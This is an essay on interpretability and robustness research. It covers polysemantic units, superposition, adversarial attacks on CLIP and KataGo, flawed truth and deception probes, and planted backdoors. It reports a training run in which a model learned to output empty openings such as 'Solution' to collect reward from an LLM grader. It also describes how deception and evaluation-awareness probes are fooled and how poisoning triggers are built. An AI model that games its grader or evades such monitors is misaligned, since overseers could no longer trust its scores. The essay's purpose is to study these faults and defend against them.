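A search program combined concepts with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each step. It found the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for one unit. For another unit, the best single concept was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A ten-concept formula that covered pitches, courts and baseball fields, but not football fields, scored 0.17, so the unit responds to sports grounds in general.

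The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Both scores are low, but a unit can score this low without firing falsely. Suppose water covers 5% of the area in the photographs, and a unit is active on 0.5% of the area, all of it water. The unit makes no mistakes but scores only 0.1. If half its activity fell on other things, it would score about 0.05.

A formula can also use only concepts that somebody has labeled. One unit that detects vertical rails was described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because the photographs had no label for rails. If nobody had labeled bacteria, no formula for a diamond detector could mention them. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) add in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that these formulas describe only a unit's highest activity, and they extend the method to lower ranges.

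### Units with several meanings

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual units, and most of their examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its units responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images made to excite this unit contain whiskers, fur and shiny car bodies, so it seems to respond to separate things rather than to a likeness between cat eyes and headlights. Researchers call such units polysemantic. They make circuits hard to follow, because a connection between two units with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relationships.

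Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units in their scene network. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. They then used the formulas to make the network fail. One unit that supports the output "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's output changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

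This is a close natural parallel to the bacteria. The trigger is arbitrary, and it didn't work across other networks trained on the same photographs. A different edit worked in many of them. A unit that responds to water that isn't blue supports the answer "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto". A fault that several networks share probably comes from the training photographs.

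Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One unit responds to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushes the answer towards "contradiction". When the first sentence described three women preparing a meal and the second said that the ladies are cooking, the network correctly answered that the second follows from the first. When the second sentence became "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first neither confirms nor rules out, the network answered "contradiction".

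The researchers built these examples by hand, so they don't give a failure rate. They also measured more broadly how the network's accuracy when a unit is active relates to how well a formula describes that unit. In the scene network, the correlation was 0.31, so accuracy tended to be higher when better-described units were active. In the sentence network, it was −0.60, so accuracy tended to be lower. Mu and Andreas explain that judging whether one sentence follows from another takes more than simple rules about words, so a unit that such a rule describes well is probably using a shortcut. By the same reasoning, a supposed diamond detector is a bad one if the label "shiny" describes it very closely.

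### Written words in CLIP

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some CLIP units respond to the same subject in many forms. A Spider-Man unit responds to photographs of the costume, comic-book drawings, spiders and an image of the word "spider". In a sample of 50 units, they could interpret 76%. Another 18% were polysemantic, and they couldn't explain the remaining 6%.

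OpenAI describes a finance unit that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog can make the network classify the dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues measured such attacks by printing short texts over 1,000 photographs, which changed 7% to 8% of the pixels.

| Text added to the photograph | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
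| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

Whether the units are firing falsely depends on what the network is used for. CLIP learned from captions, and a photograph with "pizza" written across it may well have a caption about pizza, so responding to the word was useful in training. The response becomes a mistake when somebody uses the network to name the object in the picture. Byrnes raised the same difficulty about the AI's and the programmer's ideas of a diamond.

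Some CLIP units respond to things that share little except part of a name. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues suggest that a superficial overlap in one form, such as spelling, may spread to other forms, though they haven't ruled out coincidence. A network that learns from captions could link the gemstone to the diamond shape in the same way, because English uses one word for both. This would be a possible mechanism for one of the oddest parts of Turner's example.

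Units can also combine meanings in harmful ways. OpenAI found one that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, an association that had already caused photo-tagging incidents in other models.

### One unit, different datasets

A unit's label may describe the dataset better than it describes the unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied units in the final layer of the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meanings of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most strongly began with dates and described events. In novels, they showed characters taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Each list suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

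Annotators found patterns in 80% of the lists of sentences sorted by individual units, and in 82% of the lists sorted by random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 units. They found patterns in only 14% of random sets of ten sentences. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as units did, a pattern in a unit's list is weak evidence that the unit has a meaning. Each unit also showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

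This happens partly because BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space of possible activities. Similarly, if addresses were sorted from south to north, the last ten French ones would all be near Dunkirk, and the last ten Italian ones would be in South Tyrol. Someone who saw only the French addresses might conclude that the order reflects closeness to Dunkirk.

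Some relationships between units and words held across datasets. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a unit's activity rose. It did in 27% of the unit-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7% of pairs showed a steady trend in both.

This weakens the evidence for false firings as well as for clean detectors. If unit 221 never stood for songs, its response to dates isn't a mistake. The illusion may be weaker in other networks, since *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that individual CLIP units were easier to interpret than random directions.

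### Superposition

One unit in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads this signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition. A network in superposition represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units. It can do this by giving each feature a direction, a particular mixture of unit activities. Two units allow only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

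Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature j as

reading = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is how strongly feature j is present, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The product vⱼ · vᵢ measures the overlap between two directions, from zero when they are perpendicular to 1 when they are the same.

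Suppose "diamond" has the direction (1, 0) in a layer of two units and "bacterial colony" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. The diamond detector subtracts 0.7 from its reading and outputs zero if the result is negative.

| Input | Activity of the two units | Diamond reading | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond, strength 1 | 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| A colony, strength 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
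| A colony, strength 3 | 1.8, 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the detector fires falsely, and more than three times as strongly as it does for the diamond. If the training data contains only colonies of strength 1, the detector makes no mistakes and the network saves space.

Superposition can also produce a trigger with several conditions. Suppose that "this organism", "diamond-shaped" and "third Tuesday" each overlap with "diamond" by 0.3. Any two of them at strength 1 give a reading of 0.6, which is below the threshold, while all three give 0.9 and fire the detector. The date was the hardest part of Turner's example to explain by a preference for simple rules, but here it needs no separate rule. However, the detector fires at a strength of only 0.2, which is weaker than its response to a diamond. Doubling all three features raises this to 1.1, but then any two of them also fire the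 detector, so it is harder to get a very strong response to one exact combination by simple overlap.

### Overlap and adversarial examples

Accidental overlaps usually cancel because they are as likely to be negative as positive. In a layer of 512 units, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, so a hundred unrelated features, each at strength 1, might shift the diamond reading by about 0.4, which is below the threshold in the worked example. Someone who picks a hundred features that all have positive overlaps can shift it by about 3.5.

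Such a deliberate choice may explain some adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per dimension, but left open how much this mattered in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions. Its toy networks had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the data, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

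Gorton and Lewis then trained the toy networks on adversarial examples, which made them more robust and reduced their superposition. Networks without this training had about twice as much average overlap between features.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared ordinary and robust versions of it. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions' activity more accurately, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack on the images also raised the average number of active features in the last layer they examined from 126 to 351, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. They acknowledge that these are indirect measures and that adversarial examples may have other causes.

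Stevinson and colleagues showed that overlap is enough to cause the vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. In their toy networks, successful attacks closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps. When a network had room to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In image classifiers trained on ten classes, the predicted and actual attack patterns had a correlation of 0.89 when the last layer was limited to two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

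Weight decay can remove an idle fault, as noted earlier, but their results show that it can also push the remaining features closer together. In image classifiers without a built-in squeeze, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These overlaps were largely the same in networks trained from different random seeds, and similar classes such as cats and dogs lay close together. A diamond detector is therefore more likely to respond to a diamond lookalike than to bacteria. But in toy networks whose features occurred independently, the arrangement varied widely between seeds. Features that often occurred together ended up further apart, which reduced interference between them. Diamonds and bacteria rarely appear in the same scene, so there is little pressure during training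 to keep them apart.

### Probes that follow the wrong property

Many studies of language models look for a concept by training a probe on the model's internal activity. The model may not use the property the probe reads, so a probe's mistake isn't necessarily a false firing in the model, but it does show how easily researchers can mislabel a direction.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses truth probes that did badly on negated statements, and concludes that they had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this, suggesting that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes generalized well between simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, regardless of the prompt template.

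von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, which answered either as normal assistants or as characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. The score they used is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that the probe gets the order wrong every time.

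Most of the probes did well at first, but every false answer and no true answer came with instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same character instructions. In another test they made the true answer break a formatting rule. For example, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the correct total appeared in round ones.

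| Probe's training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false facts, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

These scores are for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe with the most training data got the formatting test almost perfectly backwards because it tracked obedience instead of truth. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training included cases in which the model was told to give the wrong answer, so an obedient answer was a false one. This is the same remedy as in Turner's example of sapphires and chairs, and it worked for the proxies they had identified.

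In another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for known proxies almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared the same character instructions. It must have been responding to something the tests didn't cover.

Probes for deception have a similar problem. *Position* (2026) tested earlier deception probes on sarcasm, on games where the model gives only wrong answers, and on lines the model recites or translates. The probes often raised false alarms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes, more favourably, that probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content. Its training examples pair the same statement with instructions to pretend to be honest or deceptive, so a probe can't distinguish them by the statement's content. But it could still learn to recognise pretending, which would also explain the false alarms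 on recited lines.

Other probes are meant to show whether a model represents a prompt as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes from the difference between a model's average activity in test settings and in ordinary ones, and compared them with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, argued that studies of this kind rarely separate whether a prompt is a test from whether it is formatted like one. She trained a probe on standard test questions and ordinary user requests, then had another model rewrite some of the requests as test-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of her conversational test prompts.

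After training on all four combinations of purpose and format, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests and correctly classified every conversational test prompt. But the conversational tests used for training and evaluation all came from one dataset, so the probe may partly be detecting that dataset. The study also used only one fairly small model, with 8 billion weights. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes across four benchmarks, and the best had a median score of only 0.661. Another scored 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median was below 0.5.

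### Detectors that are specific to their object

Some detectors still appear accurate after much closer study. Olah and colleagues studied units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. Images made to excite these units contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. The units also responded to drawn curves, but did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. As the researchers rotated a picture, one unit stopped responding and the unit for the next angle became active. The weights leading into the units formed an understandable method of detecting curves, and later units used the signal to detect circles and spirals. When the researchers set weights by hand to carry out the same method, the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

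Olah and colleagues accept that something else might, in rare cases, also trigger the units, and say they didn't understand what many of the smaller weights were for. Seven kinds of evidence established what these units usually detect, but could not rule out a fault as rare as the one in Turner's example.

Goh and colleagues measured how specifically a more abstract CLIP unit responds to Donald Trump. They sorted about 650 images by hand into categories. Above 30 standard deviations of activity, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Lower activity was less specific, and the unit also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. A network could therefore use this unit as a fairly good Trump detector only with a high threshold, because with a low one it would often confuse him with people around him.

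### How often false firings change behaviour

Units with unrelated meanings are common. Allowing for the small samples, the true share is probably between 10% and 31% in the CLIP layer and between 24% and 40% in the scene network. These figures depend on human judgements about what counts as unrelated and exclude any trigger too rare to appear among the inputs the researchers examined.

Probably far fewer of these second meanings cause mistakes on ordinary inputs. The rest of the network learned its weights with the polysemantic units already in place, and training would have penalised frequent errors. InceptionV1 can store cars in its dog units because later layers combine many units, and a car activates a different combination from a dog. None of these studies measures how often an unaltered photograph or sentence changes the network's answer by making a unit fire falsely. The closest measurement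 is the 0.31 correlation in the scene network, where a formula's fit to a unit accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between units.

The error rate is much higher when somebody chooses the input to cause errors. CLIP classified 74% of a set of photographs correctly, but adding a single word to each photograph changed its answer to the one the attacker intended in up to 97% of cases. An agent that searches widely for plans with high detector scores could have the same effect as an attacker, because such a search tends to select plans whose scores are too high (the optimiser's curse).

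## Faults found by searching against strong systems

Researchers fooled CLIP with printed words, but CLIP also made many mistakes on unaltered photographs. Much more capable systems have serious faults of this kind too, including Go programs that beat every human player and language models that grade answers much as people do. In both cases, the fault was found when another system was trained in a way that rewarded finding it.

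### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. Captures can take dozens of moves to prepare, so a good player has to judge early whether a group is safe.

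KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. A search uses the network to explore sequences of moves. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. The adversary started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it began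 to win.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed in positions where it estimated a win probability above 99.5% but was losing under the rules being used. This worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo without search. When the researchers blocked early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different attack. The new adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, then captures it. In one game they analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often changes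 its estimate only one move before the capture.

The attack also worked against the original KataGo, without the block on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about the level of a novice. Training it took 14% as much computing as training KataGo had, but a person can exploit the fault without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

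The same fault exists in other programs. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A novice would normally win none. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum essay about the attack, a member of the team pointed out that winning 3.5% of games against the world's top player would normally put someone in the world's top 250. KataGo's creator, David Wu, tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand and found that all three badly misjudged rings. He thought the adversary did worse against programs other than KataGo mainly because it had not trained against them.

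### Counting liberties round a ring

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Such a network could naturally count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone.

Suppose a ring of 20 stones has five liberties, and each layer passes the totals one stone further in both directions. After 20 layers, the message in each direction has come full circle and counted all five liberties, which makes 10. After 40 layers the count is 20, so a group that the opponent can capture in five moves appears to take 20. If the ring had a gap, the messages from the two sides would stop at the ends and cover different stones, so together they would count only five liberties.

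A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu argues that this takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn. He estimates that large rings in any danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so few training games required such a method. Small rings are common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them. A bias toward simple features would produce this kind of fault.

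One commenter took the result as evidence against the natural abstractions hypothesis, which Turner relies on to give the AI a diamond concept. Liberties are a very clear concept in a game with simple rules, yet KataGo apparently learned a close approximation that differs in rare positions. Another commenter replied that the network had almost learned the natural concept, and that training for robustness would probably bring it closer.

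There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgement. Wu found that the error consistently disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly inside or outside.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network. When they broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, a few channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board, even though the new colour hardly affected the score or the best next moves. Changing a stone had no such effect when the ring was already broken. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. These channels therefore respond to rings, but the error may begin earlier, because the ordinary and retrained networks already differed markedly around layer 21. The comparison also doesn't show that the channels cause the bad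 moves.

The double counting is less certain. Wu put his confidence in the general explanation at over 70% and said he had no direct confirmation. KataGo's input already includes liberty counts calculated by ordinary code, which makes a simple miscount a slightly less plausible explanation. Later work also found the same weakness in a network that doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

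### Attempted repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. Within months, the original adversary almost never beat a version that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings but built them in a slightly different place.

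Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developers' own, which by then used more ring positions. In the second, they trained KataGo against an adversary, then the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. This program reached professional level and won two of three games against professionals.

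| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | "Atari" | 512 | 81% |
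| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits an unrelated fault. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The "atari" attack is named for stones left open to capture on the next move. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, a KataGo developer said that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer were still attacks on rings.

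The defences did make attacks harder. The "atari" adversary won only 4% of games when the defended KataGo used 4,096 visits. After nine rounds, KataGo also beat nearly all the earlier adversaries it had trained against. But its defence didn't work against the new rings, which differed from the old ones in ways that make little difference to a human defender. The network seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning to judge rings in general.

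The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution. Wu had said beforehand that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. His point about rare training data still stands, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play as a cause. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither has much reason to attack a ring, so the games seldom expose the mistake.

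*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing the two designs reduced an existing adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a large improvement, but all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences also looked better until someone trained a new adversary against them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still lists the attacks on KataGo among the known weaknesses of strong Go programs.

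Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. The difficulty is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence in the nine-round experiment. Wu said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

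### Graders that accept empty answers

Language models increasingly grade the answers that other models give during training. The grader receives a question, a correct reference answer and the new answer, then labels the new answer right or wrong. The model in training gets a reward of 1 if its answer is labeled right and 0 otherwise.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a fault in this arrangement when a training run collapsed. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). It had stopped solving problems and wrote only opening phrases such as "Solution", which the grader marked as correct.

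The researchers then gave a range of graders ten nearly empty answers to questions from five collections, mostly mathematics and general reasoning. The answers included a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. The table gives the share of these answers that each grader marked correct, both on average across all answers and collections and for the worst combination of answer and collection.

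| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These graders do well on ordinary answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.90 and Qwen2.5-72B's was 0.88. A developer who checked only ordinary answers would have had no reason to expect the fault.

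Larger graders did not reliably accept fewer empty answers. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest accepted the fewest but was almost useless as a grader. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions graded well and had low error rates, but error rates rose again in the two largest. Asking a grader to reason first, then taking a majority vote of five attempts, lowered the average error rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%.

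Hiding the question from the grader often helped more. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on a set of school arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because the grader had been solving the problems itself and then approving its own solutions. But on open-ended questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a grader often needs to see such a question to judge the answer.

Zhao and colleagues nearly removed the fault by retraining the grader. They had a model write out solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these 20,000 openings as wrong. None of them matched the ten test answers. As the table shows, ordinary training as a grader had already removed most of the errors, and adding the openings removed most of the rest. The retrained 7-billion-weight grader still agreed with people at 0.90. However, the test answers were fixed, and Go programs also learned to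 resist fixed attacks. A harder test would be to train a new model against the repaired grader for a long time.

### The adversary's search and the agent's own

Like the fault in the diamond detector, the ring fault went unnoticed in normal use. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it to analyse games, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before them. But rings are far more common than the trigger in the bacteria example, which appeared in roughly one in four billion training plans.

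The adversary also found the ring gradually. Partway through training, it was winning by capturing large groups with few liberties, only some of which were rings. It then moved to rings, and later to rings that took more moves to capture, which worked better against deeper search. It won more games at each stage. A search could find the bacteria gradually only if the diamond detector also responded to partial formations.

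Both cases are consistent with Turner's claim about the bacteria, which concerns an agent that isn't looking for errors. The adversary was rewarded for beating KataGo, so training pushed it to find KataGo's errors. The model trained against the grader had a similar incentive, whether or not it represented the grader. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the incentive to exploit a helper system as high when the helper supplies the reward, and low when a model only imitates examples. Turner's own argument against graders predicts this kind of failure.

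KataGo itself is a closer parallel to that agent, because it chooses moves by searching with its own faulty evaluations. If such a search always led towards false firings, KataGo's games against itself should have contained many rings, but Wu's estimate suggests that rings were very rare. This modestly supports Turner. However, KataGo rated a ring no higher than any other safe group, so building one would have done little to raise its evaluation. The diamond detector scores the bacteria far above any real diamond, so the optimiser's curse would have much more effect there.

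KataGo also has a check that the diamond agent may lack. When its search follows a line of play as far as the capture, it removes the stones according to the rules, whatever the network's estimate was. More search therefore helps. In ten positions where KataGo missed its last chance to win when searching with 1,600 visits, it found the right move in eight with 500,000 visits. But the adversary learned to set traps that take longer to play out. In five positions from games against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo did not find a winning move even with a billion.

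Turner's agent, unlike KataGo, knows about its fault and can decline to think about bacteria. Avoiding a fault is harder in a game because the opponent chooses half the moves. One commenter on the forum essay doubted that a program could protect itself by never building rings, since it couldn't win at Go that way. Turner's agent would have a similar problem if it worked with people or other AIs who knew about the fault, because they could propose a detailed bacteria plan even if the agent never came up with one itself.

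## How well inspection methods find a planted fault

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo misjudges rings, but nobody knows how many other faults it has, so we can't tell from this case what share of faults a search will find. To measure that share, researchers plant a fault in a network and count how often people or programs identify it without being told what it is. Security researchers call a planted fault a backdoor or trojan. They usually create it by data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer.

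Inspection methods differ most in what the inspector must start with. Some require a guess at what triggers the fault, some require an example of the trigger, and a few require only the network.

### Swapping objects and searching datasets

Controlled swaps, like Turner's scenes with a sapphire or five chairs, show whether a particular object causes a response, but they can't find a trigger that nobody thinks to test. A detector can pass the tests for every known proxy and still fail a test for another proxy, as one of von Klinski and colleagues' lie detectors did.

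Searching a large dataset for the strongest responses doesn't require guessing the trigger, but it misses any trigger that the dataset lacks. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, argue that this limits every method that relies on a dataset.

Having an example of the trigger may not be enough to find the fault either. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. They checked whether each method highlighted a planted patch in images that contained one. Most struggled to do better than a simple program that marks edges.

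### Building inputs from scratch

Casper and colleagues also tested methods that construct a trigger without any example of it. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier with 1,000 possible answers, poisoning about one training image in 3,000 for most triggers and one in 1,500 for the rest. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this kind worked |
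|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | A smiley face changes any answer to "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | The texture of elephant skin changes any answer to "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that is naturally in the image | A fork changes any answer to "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked only on one kind of picture. For example, a green star made the classifier mistake a wallet for an orangutan, while the training data also included correctly labelled pictures of other objects with green stars. These triggers are the most like Turner's trigger, which needs several conditions at once.

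The researchers compared nine methods of building images that push the classifier towards the wrong answer. For each trigger, they made 100 images with each method and kept the ten that did this best. They showed these to 100 people per method, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no method got people above 50% overall. No method was generally successful at revealing the style triggers.

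The best methods adjusted the settings of an image generator, which tends to produce recognisable objects, or looked for natural photographs that had a similar effect on the network. Pictures made to excite individual units inside the network were less useful than pictures made to excite the output unit for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that pictures made for single units show many things unrelated to the trigger.

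This approach can find a trigger that nobody has thought of, but the experiment made the task easier. The researchers knew which answer the trigger produced and built images for that answer, and the survey listed the trigger among its options. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be much harder to find.

### Ablation and sparse autoencoders

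Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. If m is some measure of the network's output on an input x, the effect of a part a is

effect = m(x, with a set to zero) − m(x)

Ablation shows whether the network uses a detector, which the detector's activity alone can't show. But it measures the effect only on the inputs the inspector runs. If a part is already at zero on all of those inputs, ablating it changes nothing, even though the part might affect the network's output on other inputs.

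Because many units are polysemantic, switching one off can disturb several things at once. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used to compare image classifiers, try to separate the different meanings. Each one rewrites the activity x of a layer as

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

where each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ that is zero or more, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

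(reconstruction error)² + c · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The penalty c on every feature's strength encourages describing each input with a few features and leaving the rest at zero. People then name a feature by reading the texts where it is strongest.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to remove an unintended cue from a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and the data gave no way to tell that it was the wrong cue.

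The researchers calculated which features contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data and got a circuit of 67 features. They read examples for each feature and judged 55 to be unrelated to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The worst group in the table is the one of these four that the classifier labeled correctly least often.

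| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then more training on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 units removed instead, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

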